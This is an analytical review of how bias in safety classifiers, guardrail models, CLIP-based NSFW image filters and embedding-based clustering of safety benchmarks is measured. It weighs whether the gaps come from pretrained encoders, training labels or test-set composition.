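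Adding HateCheck's own definition of hate speech to the prompt did not reliably close the gap, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition does not mention immigration status, and Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4's weights were the same in both tests, so a policy's wording alone can more than double a gap. A classifier head on frozen embeddings has no written policy, so it has no equivalent source of bias.

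The identity swap shows that the group's name changes the verdict, but not where the model learned to treat the name differently. Wang and Song point out that fine-tuned BERT classifiers made about twice as many errors on abuse of women in 2021, and they conclude that the problem is structural. Since the problem recurs in such different models, a quirk of one encoder is unlikely to explain it. The models could still share prejudices learned from similar pretraining text, or from people who label abuse of women as a personal quarrel.

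Some of the gap may also reflect HateCheck's labels. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to one person, while "that trans person" draws attention to the group. A threat to murder "that trans person" is therefore stronger evidence of hatred towards the group mentioned than the same threat against "that woman". Keeping the other words identical does not fully control for this difference.

### How a test set can create a gap

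In the same study, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. This gap partly reflects the choice of test sentences, not just a reaction to the mention of Black people. HateCheck contains reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, for only some of the groups, and these accounted for 8 of GLM's 13 false positives on statements about Black people.

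Suppose a filter wrongly flags 2% of ordinary harmless statements and 40% of harmless statements containing reclaimed slurs, whichever group they concern. The test set has 100 ordinary statements about each of two groups, plus 25 statements containing reclaimed slurs for the first group only. The filter wrongly flags 2 + 10 = 12 of the 125 statements about the first group, or 9.6%, but only 2% of those about the second. The 7.6-point gap comes entirely from including reclaimed slurs for only one group.

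On the 96 harmless templates that exist for all seven groups, GLM's false-positive rate for Black people was 3.6 points above the average for the other groups, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 7.8. (The 3.6% error rate above is a separate figure.) Wang and Song say that the false-positive gaps largely vanish when the comparison is limited to these shared templates. For GLM, it would be fairer to say that the gap shrinks by about half, since the original rate for Black people was at least 6.8 points above every other group's. The remaining gap amounts to three or four sentences, too few to support a firm conclusion either way.

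Benchmark composition explains a gap between groups, but the errors are still harmful because Black users who reclaim a slur lose their posts. These errors occur because the model fails to recognise speech within a group, not because it reacts to every mention of the group, so they need a different fix. Removing an association between "Black" and hostility from the encoder might not help with reclaimed slurs.

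An error unrelated to group identity can also affect some groups more than others. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 statements that quoted hate speech to challenge it, at similar rates for all groups. On a real platform, people who often face abuse probably quote it more often, so they would lose more posts. An audit that counted false positives by group would find a gap, but swapping the identities in the posts would not reproduce it.

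*Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, found a similar mix of errors. The services relied heavily on group names. They tended to flag reclaimed terms, counter-speech and neutral descriptions that mentioned Black people, Jews, gay people or Muslims, but missed coded hate that named no group, especially against LGBTQIA+ and disabled people. Either the labels or the encoder could cause this reliance, and the audit cannot show which because customers of the services see only the outputs.

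### Guardrails and word lists on web text

HateCheck's sentences are short and artificial. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, instead used sentences from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. They compared three guardrail models with four filters that developers use to remove unwanted text before pretraining. The filters are two word lists, a simple fastText classifier called Dolma, and HateBERT, a BERT model retrained on posts from banned Reddit communities.

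The table shows the share of sentences each system flagged, by the group mentioned. "Shutterstock" is a filter that removes any sentence containing a word from a list of sexual vocabulary.

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |
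| Shutterstock word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Dolma | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

All three guardrails and the Shutterstock word list flagged sentences about transgender people and women more often. The list has no encoder, so its gaps cannot come from pretrained embeddings. The guardrails' gaps may partly have the same source as the list's, which is that the sentences about some groups contained more sexual vocabulary. The list may still be unfair, since Stranisci and colleagues note that such lists also suppress harmless writing by queer people and sex educators. HateBERT showed no gap, but this is weak evidence of equal treatment because it flagged almost nothing.

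The figures for Central America make this explanation more plausible. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central American countries or nationalities, compared with 26.2% for other regions. But 99.3% of the same Central American sentences contained a word from the Shutterstock list of sexual terms. Many probably came from pornographic or escort websites, so the high flag rate is little evidence of how Llama Guard would treat a news report from Honduras.

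Another problem is that the group comparisons used only the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. Llama Guard's 38.1% is therefore its flag rate for transgender mentions in those sentences. If the sexual word list flagged most of the sentences about transgender people, while the toxicity classifier flagged more of those about cisgender people, any guardrail that reacts to sexual content would show a gap. Swapping the group names in the same sentences would have tested whether the name itself mattered, but Stranisci and colleagues did not do this.

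Two linguistics students judged whether 500 sentences should be removed from training data. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter flagged and 91.3% of those that a guardrail flagged. The sample deliberately included many cases on which the systems disagreed, so these figures are not false positive rates for ordinary text. The students were also not asked whether the sentences were unsafe. One student wanted to keep an advertisement for call girls because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. All three guardrails had labelled it unsafe, which their policies may well require.

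Comparing the guardrails with one another doesn't isolate the effect of the pretrained model either, because they also differ in their labelled data and definitions of harm. MD-Judge started from Mistral-7B and learned a scheme with 66 categories of harm, while Llama Guard 3 learned 14 categories based on Meta's usage policy. On sentences that no filter had flagged, intellectual property and privacy accounted for 68.6% of Llama Guard 3's unsafe verdicts, while representation and toxicity accounted for 75.1% of MD-Judge's.

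### Different flag rates are not always errors

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective API, Google Cloud's text moderation and Clarifai on online comments that mention groups. Their main measure, demographic parity, compares how often a system flags comments about a minority and about a majority:

gap = |P(flagged | minority) − P(flagged | majority)|

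OpenAI's service had a gap of 0.132 for sexual orientation, 0.074 for gender, 0.051 for ethnicity and 0.033 for disability. The gap was largest for sexual orientation in all four services.

The measure doesn't check flags against the correct labels, so it counts justified flags as well as mistakes. If 30% of the comments about gay people in a dataset were abusive and 17% of those about straight people were, a perfect filter would have a gap of 0.13, while one that flagged everything would have a gap of 0. Google's service seemed the fairest of the four, but it also flagged a much larger share of comments than the others did.

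To make the comparison fairer, Achara and Chhabra repeated it on comments that a BERT classifier had rated as negative towards the group. This helps somewhat, but a negative comment isn't necessarily abusive, and the BERT classifier may itself be biased. The comments come from a dataset with toxicity labels, so comparing false positive rates would have been more informative.

The gaps in the audit also change with the choice of comments and the threshold for a flag. On comments that mention both gender and ethnicity, OpenAI's gap for gender fell from 0.074 to 0.035, while its gap for ethnicity rose from 0.051 to 0.104. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 made Perspective fairer by this measure and Google's service less fair. The services also differ in their base models (BERT for Perspective and Clarifai, PaLM 2 for Google), training data and labels. The audit therefore identifies subjects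 that deserve closer testing, but can't attribute a gap to an encoder.

### Do models share some annotators' judgement more than others'?

People from different groups may disagree about whether a post is hateful, so a model can be biased towards one group's judgement even if it treats every group's name alike. In *Are you sure?*, Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for this bias in eight fine-tuned hate speech classifiers and three prompted language models. They compared the models' outputs with labels from white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women.

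They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's probabilities and a label, to measure how well the probabilities fit each label. They then subtracted the score for the majority's label from the score for an individual annotator's. If a model gives a probability of 0.8 to the majority's label, "hateful", the score is 0.04 for that label and 0.64 for an annotator who chose "harmless", so the difference is 0.60. They sorted the differences into negative, zero and positive, and measured how far each group's distribution was from the distribution for all annotators.

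Urbinati and colleagues conclude that models are generally most uncertain about labels from non-white people, and suggest that this may be because the pretraining text represents them poorly. Their results support this only weakly. On the larger dataset, HateBERT's divergence was 0.0034 for non-white men and 0.0045 for non-white women, compared with 0.00005 for white men. But on the other dataset, non-white men had the lowest divergence of any group for most models.

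The measure also depends heavily on the annotators. When annotators agree with the majority, the difference is zero, whatever the model predicts. The share of zeros therefore depends only on how often a group dissents, and the model affects only the sign of the remaining differences. This may explain why, on the smaller dataset, 10 of the 11 models had almost the same divergence for non-white women, between 0.0015 and 0.0018. The exception, Twitter-Roberta-Base, has exactly the same five values as a different model has on the other dataset, which suggests a copying error.

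Even a clear difference between the models would not show what pretraining contributed, because the fine-tuned classifiers differed in both their training data and their base models.

### Dialect and language

Some of the best evidence that labels cause bias comes from research on dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which Sap and colleagues found that hate speech classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators became significantly less likely to call it offensive. The tweets were the same, so some of the bias came from how people labelled them. The pretrained model may also have contributed.

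Newer tests still find differences between groups. *Not Safe for All* (2026) compares the safety systems of image generators on prompts in five English dialects. One text filter, NSFW-T, blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English 28 percentage points more often than those in Standard American English. Another, LatentGuard, flagged toxic prompts in African American English about 19 points more often. Indian English showed almost no gap. Typing errors that altered the prompts by a similar amount did not account for the results, so the filters were not simply reacting to unusual spelling. However, this test does not separate the effect of the encoder from that of the labels used to train the filter.

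*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found a related bias in reward models, which score a chatbot's possible answers during training. These models matched human preferences 4% less often on African American English than on White Mainstream English, and often scored White Mainstream English higher. The bias may come from the human preferences that reward models learn from, so this result can't be attributed to pretraining either.

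Achara and Chhabra cite a 2023 study in which Nogara and colleagues found that Perspective API moderated German content more than content in other languages. That study examined a finished commercial service, so it has the same limitation. The Singapore filter's failure on Tamil is better evidence about an encoder, though it concerns the language a text is written in rather than how a filter treats the groups named in it.

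### Blaming the base model and working around it

In *Diagnosing Hate Speech Classification*, Yang (2024, not the Yang who wrote *The Dialect Tax*) tried to trace a classifier's errors to its base model. The classifier was a logistic regression on frozen embeddings from NV-Embed-v2, then the leading model on a widely used embedding benchmark. The classifier was 94% accurate on held-out comments but missed some short posts with obvious racial slurs.

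NV-Embed-v2 was built from Mistral-7B, so Yang asked a chat version of Mistral-7B for the most offensive slur against Black people. It answered "the N-word". Yang concluded that the base model censors itself and that this limits the embedding model. But a chat model can recognise a word that it does not write, and the chat version has had training that the base model has not. Testing the conclusion would require training the same head on embeddings from a different encoder, or checking whether NV-Embed-v2's embeddings distinguish the slurs from harmless words.

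The labels are another possible cause. When Yang checked a sample of disagreements between the classifier and the human annotators, the classifier was right in 70% of them. Some of the training labels were probably wrong too. The analysis also looked at which comments the classifier missed and didn't test whether its error rates differed between groups.

In *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024) aimed to reduce bias without locating its source. They fed the scores of three existing safety classifiers into a small new model and left the classifiers unchanged. They trained the small model on texts rewritten to mention different groups, and gave extra weight to the groups it had treated worst.

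Their fairness measure is the variance of a model's scores across versions of a text that differ only in the group named, averaged over all texts. If three versions score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, the mean is 0.2 and the variance is 0.02. The average variance was 66.2% lower for hate and 61.9% lower for violence than in the same kind of small model without this correction. A 66.2% fall in variance means the typical spread of the scores fell by about 42%. On the original test set, the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the scores separate harmful from harmless texts, fell by 1.8% for hate.

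Some individual hate scores changed a great deal, falling from 0.50 to 0.02 on a request for advice for someone coming out as gay and rising from 0.11 to 0.94 on a request for a letter threatening Latinos. Better training data for the final stage can evidently correct much of the bias even if the encoders stay the same, as in the invented case of a head that learns to subtract false hostility. A successful correction therefore doesn't show that the encoders were unbiased.

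### Changing only the base model

A more direct test would be to fine-tune several base models on the same labelled data and compare their errors by group, but none of these audits of current systems does this. *Your fairness may vary* (Baldini, Wei and colleagues, 2021) came closest, fine-tuning more than a dozen older pretrained language models on two toxicity tasks. Models with similar accuracy could differ widely in fairness, and model size explained little of the difference.

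Baldini and colleagues also found that fairness can vary even more than accuracy when only the amount of training data or the random starting point changes. So if one training run with Llama is less fair to women than one run with Qwen, the difference may be due to chance. To attribute it to the base models, an experimenter would need several runs of each, and the difference between models would have to exceed the difference between runs of the same model.

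Na's experiments already have part of this design. They train LeanGuard and two language models, Llama-3.2-1B and T5-base, on the same examples, three times each. Without written reasoning, the two language models had average F1 scores of 81.42 and 80.02, a little below LeanGuard's. These scores measure overall performance, not whether one guardrail misses more hate against women than another. Running all three on HateCheck's matched templates would provide that comparison with little extra work. The guardrails would still differ in more than their base models, because Na updated every weight in LeanGuard but only a small set of added weights in Llama-3.2-1B.

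## Do image-text embeddings carry bias into image safety filters?

With images, bias in the encoder is easier to separate from bias in the labels, because two well-known filters use the same frozen encoder, CLIP, but turn its embeddings into labels differently. Both filters block images that are "not safe for work" (NSFW), usually because they are sexual. In one audit, the first filter wrongly flagged 18.5% of harmless web pictures of women and 0.7% of harmless web pictures of men. The second wrongly flagged 5.5% for women and 4.1% for men. The encoder alone can't explain such different gaps, though it may contribute to both.

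### How CLIP labels an image

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained together on 400 million images with English captions. Training raises the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption, and lowers the similarity between that image and the other captions in the batch. A developer can then classify images without further training by writing a description of each category and measuring how similar an image is to each description. Researchers call this zero-shot classification.

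The safety checker that Hugging Face distributes with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 works this way. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, describe its steps:

1. Stable Diffusion generates an image from the user's prompt.
2. The checker embeds the image with a frozen CLIP encoder called ViT-L/14.
3. It calculates the cosine similarity between the image and 17 stored text embeddings, each representing an NSFW concept.
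4. If any similarity exceeds a preset threshold, the checker labels the image NSFW and returns a black image instead.

The calculation is the same as in a system that compares posts with stored threats, except that the stored items are descriptions. Small shifts in similarity scores can matter because CLIP rarely gives an image and a text a high score. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) applied CLIP's ViT-L/14 to 12.8 million image-caption pairs from the web, and only 30% scored above 0.243.

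An auditor needs to know the 17 concepts to judge whether a wrong flag comes from the encoder or from an overly broad concept. Leu and colleagues write that nobody has revealed the concepts, but *UnsafeBench* (2024), a benchmark for image safety classifiers, cites a public settings file for the checker's unsafe concepts.

The other filter comes from LAION, which assembled the image-text collections used to train Stable Diffusion. It also embeds images with a frozen ViT-L/14, but a three-layer classifier head then scores each embedding from 0 to 1. LAION trained the head on about 242,000 images from its LAION-5B collection. The documentation for NVIDIA's *image.classifiers.nsfw* module describes the same head, so developers outside LAION can easily adopt it.

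### One encoder, two filters

Leu and colleagues ran both filters on photographs annotated with each person's apparent gender. They used 11,106 pictures from Google Conceptual Captions, which was gathered automatically from the web, and 11,628 from MSCOCO, which mostly shows everyday scenes. They also tested NSFW-CNN, an image classifier that does not use CLIP. The table shows false positive rates.

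| Filter | Web pictures, women | Web pictures, men | Everyday scenes, women | Everyday scenes, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION head on CLIP | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Stable Diffusion checker on CLIP | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| NSFW-CNN, without CLIP | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Leu and colleagues did not adjust the thresholds to make the filters equally strict, but unequal strictness can't account for the difference. If LAION raised its threshold until the head flagged 5.5% of the web pictures of women, the rate for men would stay at 0.7% or fall. The gap would still be at least 4.8 points, compared with 1.4 for the Stable Diffusion checker.

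Both filters use the same encoder, so the larger gap must come from the head, probably from its training images. If most of the sexual images in that set showed women, the head could have learned to treat a woman's face as a sign of sexual content. Heat maps support this explanation. Leu and colleagues made them by covering random parts of each image and recording how the score changed, and found that the LAION filter relied mainly on faces. In one picture, it focused on a woman's face although the man beside her was showing much more skin. The filters flagged few men, and many of those had a feminine or gender-nonconforming appearance.

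NSFW-CNN's gap fits the same explanation, since it arose without CLIP. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) also found that three NSFW classifiers with similar architectures differed considerably in how many harmless artworks they flagged, and suggested that their different training data was one reason.

The Stable Diffusion checker also mistakenly flagged sausages, bananas and doughnuts, which neither of the other filters did. CLIP apparently places these foods close to at least one of the 17 concepts. Of 11,685 pictures without people, the checker flagged 131 and the LAION filter flagged one.

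The checker's small gender gap doesn't show that it is the better filter, because Leu and colleagues had no suitable set of NSFW images and could not measure how much sexual content each filter missed. They also assumed that all the test photographs were harmless. Google Conceptual Captions excludes images that triggered a pornography detector, but it could still contain underwear advertisements, which probably show women more often than men. The LAION filter's larger gender gap may partly be due to its recognising such borderline pictures better.

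The Stable Diffusion checker showed a larger gap by skin tone than by gender. On the web pictures, it flagged 5.2% of people with lighter skin and 1.6% of those with darker skin. The checker has no trained head, so this gap could come from bias in CLIP itself. But NSFW-CNN also flagged people with lighter skin more often, so the two sets of pictures may have differed in content. Changing a person's apparent skin tone while keeping the pose, clothes and background the same would test whether content explains the gap.

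### When the generated picture is sexualised

If an image generator sexualises one group, even a filter that makes no mistakes can block more pictures of that group. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion returned an average of 7 to 10 black squares per 50 images for prompts about women from countries such as Mexico and Egypt. A separate detector gave images of Latin American women an average "sexy" score of 0.63, compared with 0.11 for women from the UK.

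That detector could be biased too, but the researchers also looked at the images. Those of American and European women were mostly headshots, while those of Latin American, Indian and Egyptian women emphasised breasts and hips. The safety checker may therefore have been right to block many of the images in the second group. A user who asks for a picture of a Mexican woman still gets fewer usable images, but changing the filter would not change how the generator depicts her.

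CLIP-type encoders can also have such associations. *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification Bias* (Wolfe et al., 2022) reports that nine models trained with CLIP's method tend to treat women as sexual objects. The study tested the encoders, so it doesn't show how many harmless pictures a filter built on them would block.

Filters can also fail these groups by letting sexual images through. LAION used CLIP to mark each image in its LAION-400M collection as "UNLIKELY", "UNSURE" or "NSFW", and estimated that less than 1% of the collection was NSFW. But *Multimodal datasets* (2021) repeatedly found sexual images in searches for "Latina", "Desi" (a term for South Asians) and "nun", and judged CLIP's marks unreliable. A model trained on the collection could learn to associate those words with pornography.

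### Bias in retrieval

Image search is a simpler test of whether associations in the embeddings affect a system's output, although that output is a ranked list instead of a safety label. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) tested two sizes of CLIP and another image-text model, BLIP-2, without further training. It used portraits of Asian, Black and White men and women, and about 20,000 words that people had rated from unpleasant to pleasant. Each word appeared in a neutral sentence such as "This is the word happy".

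Their intrinsic metric applies WEAT's single-item score to each portrait. It takes the portrait's mean similarity to 25 very positive words, subtracts its mean similarity to 25 very negative words, and divides the result by the standard deviation of its similarities to all 50. Portraits of Black women had the most negative associations, with an average score of −1.43, compared with 0.45 for White women and 1.21 for Asian women.

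For the extrinsic metric, Ghate and colleagues retrieved the 500 sentences most similar to each portrait and averaged the pleasantness ratings of the words in those sentences. They calculated the rank correlation between the two metrics across 1,000 portraits from each group, some of which they made by blending faces. In other experiments, they searched for images using text or counted how often each group appeared in the results.

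The average correlation over 114 analyses was 0.83. However, 42 of these were baselines, which tested, for example, whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. The four experiments on bias itself had average correlations between 0.78 and 0.91.

High correlations are not very surprising, because both metrics use cosine similarities between the same portraits and the same collection of sentences. Ghate and colleagues reply that the relationship is not trivial, since its strength varies by group and falls as low as 0.51 for Asian men in one experiment with BLIP-2. That is a fair point, but each correlation compares portraits within one group. It therefore shows that portraits with more negative associations retrieve more negative words, but does not measure how much worse the results are for one group than for another.

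Ghate and colleagues use the word "propagation" but acknowledge that their design does not fully establish causality. They did not remove an association from the embeddings and check whether the search results improved.

### What further training changes

*From Global to Local* found little connection between CLIP's original bias and the bias of larger systems built on it. The researchers chose ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias. They connected each to the same language model, Phi-3, and trained only a small two-layer network that converts CLIP's embeddings into inputs for Phi-3. The resulting systems captioned images and answered questions about them.

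None of the 28 correlations between bias before and after this training was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06). With only ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship. But most of the correlations were weak, so a strong and general relationship is unlikely.

To explain the result, the researchers compared the models' judgements of which images resemble each other. The average agreement between models rose from 0.940 before the training to 0.994 afterwards, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each connecting network had learned to produce output that Phi-3 could use, so the differences between the CLIP models mostly disappeared. However, all ten systems could have ended up with the same bias, and comparing them would not reveal it.

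The two studies can both be right because they used CLIP differently. In zero-shot retrieval, an association in the embeddings directly changes the ranking. *Vision Language Models Performing Zero Shot Tasks Exhibit Disparities Between Gender Groups* (2023) likewise found that zero-shot models recognise some concepts better when they appear with one gender. But a network trained on top of CLIP can learn to ignore an association or rely on it more.

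The Stable Diffusion checker is a zero-shot system, while the LAION filter has a trained head on a frozen encoder, much like the connecting networks. CLIP's own associations should therefore matter more in the checker, and the training labels more in the LAION filter. The LAION filter has a much larger gender gap, which shows that further training doesn't necessarily make a filter fairer.

Measured bias also depends on the test pictures. Among 29 CLIP models in *From Global to Local*, the one with the fourth-lowest gender bias over a whole collection had the highest bias on pictures containing guitars. An audit that uses only portraits may therefore be a poor guide to how a filter treats beach photographs.

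### Tracing bias to the training images

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) examined the data used to train several public CLIP models. They used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender and race or ethnicity of almost 200 million people in the dataset. In a sample of the images, human annotators often disagreed about race, and the classifier agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with one another.

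In images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, the share of people who looked Middle Eastern was about three times as high as in the collection overall. The share of Black people was 51% higher and the share of men was 57% higher, while the share of White people was 22% lower. A filter for violent or criminal content might therefore have different biases from one for sexual content, though Girrbach and colleagues did not test any filter.

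They tested how well gender imbalances in the data predict bias in the models. For more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor", they calculated the share of matching images that showed women. They then measured whether a CLIP model trained on the same data placed the category's name closer to pictures of women or of men. A straight-line fit explained between 57% and 71% of the variation in CLIP's gender bias, depending on which pictures they measured it with. For Stable Diffusion, which was trained on similar data, it explained about 64%.

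These percentages measure how well the data predict which categories lean towards men or women. They don't mean that balancing the images would remove 60–70% of the bias. To test that, Girrbach and colleagues would have had to train new models on altered data. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few images of people who were not White fell into the categories.

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat this analysis for the encoder in the LAION filter, because OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data. That encoder also influenced LAION-400M, since LAION kept only image-caption pairs with a CLIP similarity of at least 0.3. Some of the imbalance that Girrbach and colleagues found in the data may therefore come from the earlier CLIP model.

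### Whose images CLIP removes from training data

Hong and colleagues tested how this kind of selection affects different groups. They applied the usual cut-off of 0.243 to part of CommonPool, a web collection, and compared the share of each group's image-text pairs that passed. The selection is meant to keep images whose captions describe them well, so a rejected image has failed a quality test rather than received a safety label.

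Captions containing words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions with other identity terms. Among about 11,000 pictures with a single face, those of men passed 3.8 percentage points more often than those of women. There were 42% more pictures of men than of women before filtering and 64% more afterwards. Pictures of girls, however, passed more often than those of boys, while pictures of older women passed less often than those of older men. English captions passed 48% of the time, compared with 30% for the collection as a whole, as one would expect from an encoder trained on English.

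Hong and colleagues warn that these differences don't prove that CLIP rejects an image because of the group it shows. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careless captions, which any good filter would reject. Swapping the identity terms in the captions would help separate the two explanations.

The collection had already passed through a separate NSFW filter. Hong and colleagues did not test that filter for bias between groups, but they found that it had missed some sexual material. In a sample of about 400,000 image-text pairs, 4,104 came from websites that a commercial service classed as NSFW, and 211 of those had sexually explicit captions. CLIP's quality test removed all but 11 of the 211, although it was not designed to remove sexual material.

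Developers train new CLIP models on datasets filtered in this way, so biases in the filter can carry over to those models. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* compared 131 CLIP models and found that the choice of training dataset and filtering method predicted intrinsic bias better than architecture, model size or the amount of training data did.

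## Can the choice of embedding model change what a study of safety benchmarks finds?

Researchers also use embedding models to study AI safety benchmarks. They embed the prompts from several benchmarks, cluster the embeddings and report which kinds of harm each benchmark covers. If the model groups prompts by length, or by the people they mention, such a study could report gaps in coverage that don't exist or miss real ones. Experiments on other texts show that changing the embedding model can considerably change how the same documents are grouped. The study that most directly applies this method to safety benchmarks compared only two embedding models and did not check whether its findings held for both.

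### From prompts to clusters

In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared five public collections of prompts: Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails, AILuminate, WildGuardMix and one from the company Gretel, which they call GretelAI. They calculated that they needed a sample of 8,175 prompts, then worked in five steps:

1. They removed prompts whose length was more than three standard deviations from the average.
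2. They embedded the remaining prompts, trying two encoders, MiniLM and MPNet.
3. They reduced each embedding to two numbers, which turned every prompt into a point on a flat map. They tried two methods for this, t-SNE and UMAP.
4. They grouped the points with k-means, the algorithm that Clio also uses.
5. They gave GPT-4 four prompts from each cluster and had it choose a name from Aegis 2.0's list of harm categories.

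UMAP links each prompt to its nearest neighbours in the full embedding space, with stronger links for closer neighbours. It then arranges the prompts on the map, pulling linked prompts together and pushing others apart. Most prompts keep their neighbours, but the distances between clusters can change a lot. The encoder's embeddings determine which prompts are neighbours, so its biases carry over to the map.

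Bennion and colleagues settled on MiniLM, UMAP and six clusters. They report that GretelAI concentrates on privacy and WildGuardMix on self-harm, and conclude that the prompts naturally fall into six categories of harm. They recommend that developers use such maps to find neglected harms before releasing a model.

### What the silhouette score measures

Bennion and colleagues chose their settings mainly by the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (2025) gives the same standard formula. For each point i,

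s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

a(i) is the average distance from point i to the other points in its cluster, and b(i) is the average distance from point i to the points in the nearest other cluster. The map's score is the average over all points. A value near 1 means that clusters are tight and far apart, a value near 0 means that they touch, and a negative value means that many points are closer to another cluster than to their own.

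Suppose three prompts lie on a line at positions 0, 1 and 5, and k-means puts the first two in one cluster and the third in another. For the prompt at 0, a = 1 and b = 5, so s = 4/5 = 0.80. For the prompt at 1, a = 1 and b = 4, so s = 3/4 = 0.75. The prompt at 5 is alone in its cluster, so it scores 0 by convention. The average of the three scores is 0.52.

If a different projection moved the third prompt from 5 to 10, the average would rise to 0.60, even though the prompts and their grouping stayed the same. A silhouette score calculated on a map therefore depends partly on how the map was drawn. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) points out that, for projections in general, the score does not show whether the map matches the relationships in the original data.

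The chosen configuration scored 0.470, with a margin of 0.024. Bennion and colleagues call the separation clear, but the score is below 0.5, which Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2020), in *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, give as the traditional threshold for saying that data contain clusters. They simulated datasets with known groups to see how often researchers would detect the groups. In one comparison, none of the datasets reached 0.5 without a projection, but many did after UMAP. K-means assigned points to the correct groups about equally well with and without UMAP, so the higher scores did not reflect more accurate clusters.

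All the datasets in that comparison contained real groups, so the comparison does not show how high UMAP would push the score for data without groups. Bennion and colleagues could have tested this by running their whole procedure on artificial embeddings with the same overall spread but no clusters. If those also scored around 0.47, the score would not be evidence of separate categories.

There are more specific reasons for caution about UMAP. UMAP's *Frequently Asked Questions* call k-means "a poor choice" for clustering its output, because k-means looks for round clusters and UMAP's are often other shapes. UMAP's documentation on clustering says it can also split one cluster into several. In *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction* (2026), UMAP and t-SNE separated artificial clusters that were nested inside one another. The resulting maps got high silhouette scores,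 while maps that preserved the nesting scored badly.

Other measures of cluster quality may also give different results from the silhouette score. Miller and Alexander (2024), in *Human-interpretable clustering of short-text using large language models*, compared several automated measures across 40 clusters and found that silhouette scores correlated with only one of them.

The evidence for exactly six clusters is also weak. The silhouette score peaked at six (0.455), but the elbow method, which looks for the point where adding clusters stops making them much tighter, indicated five. Bennion and colleagues chose six partly because they expected more than five, based on Aegis 2.0's list. That is a reasonable way to choose a convenient number, but it doesn't confirm that the prompts naturally form six categories.

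### How the encoder could change the findings

Several configurations had statistically similar silhouette scores, so Bennion and colleagues chose among them by speed (MiniLM with UMAP took 69.8 seconds). They did not test which encoder best reproduced categories that people had assigned to the prompts.

Clusters from two embedding models can differ even when their silhouette scores are similar. For example, a dataset might contain four prompts: a short and a long one about privacy, and a short and a long one about self-harm. One model might place prompts on the same subject 1 unit apart and prompts on different subjects 5 units apart. Another might place prompts of the same length 1 unit apart and prompts of different lengths 5 units apart. With two clusters, k-means would group the prompts by subject with the first model and by length with the second, but the silhouette score would be about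 0.80 both times.

Social bias could distort the results too. Suppose a benchmark has 200 prompts, of which 40 are hateful and another 30 are about fraud but mention an ethnic group. If the encoder places that group near hostile language, k-means might put those 30 prompts in the hate cluster. The benchmark's apparent share of hate prompts would rise from 20% to 35%, and a researcher might conclude that it needs no more of them. Prompts about privacy may be vulnerable to a different error, because they often contain personal names, which many encoders weight heavily.

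The cluster names hide such errors. Bennion and colleagues had GPT-4 name each cluster from four of its prompts, 24 in total, or about 0.3% of the planned sample. They repeated the request with the same prompts to check that the answers were consistent, but this doesn't test whether those prompts represent the cluster. GPT-4 could choose "Other" but never did, so every cluster got a name from Aegis 2.0's list, whether or not the category suited most of its prompts.

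The paper lists names for only five of its six clusters: hate, suicide and self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy, and criminal planning. A later passage mentions a cluster for controlled substances, which is probably the sixth. The paper describes the five as the "most differentiated", which suggests that the sixth was less distinct. Readers can learn little from this about how well each benchmark covers drugs.

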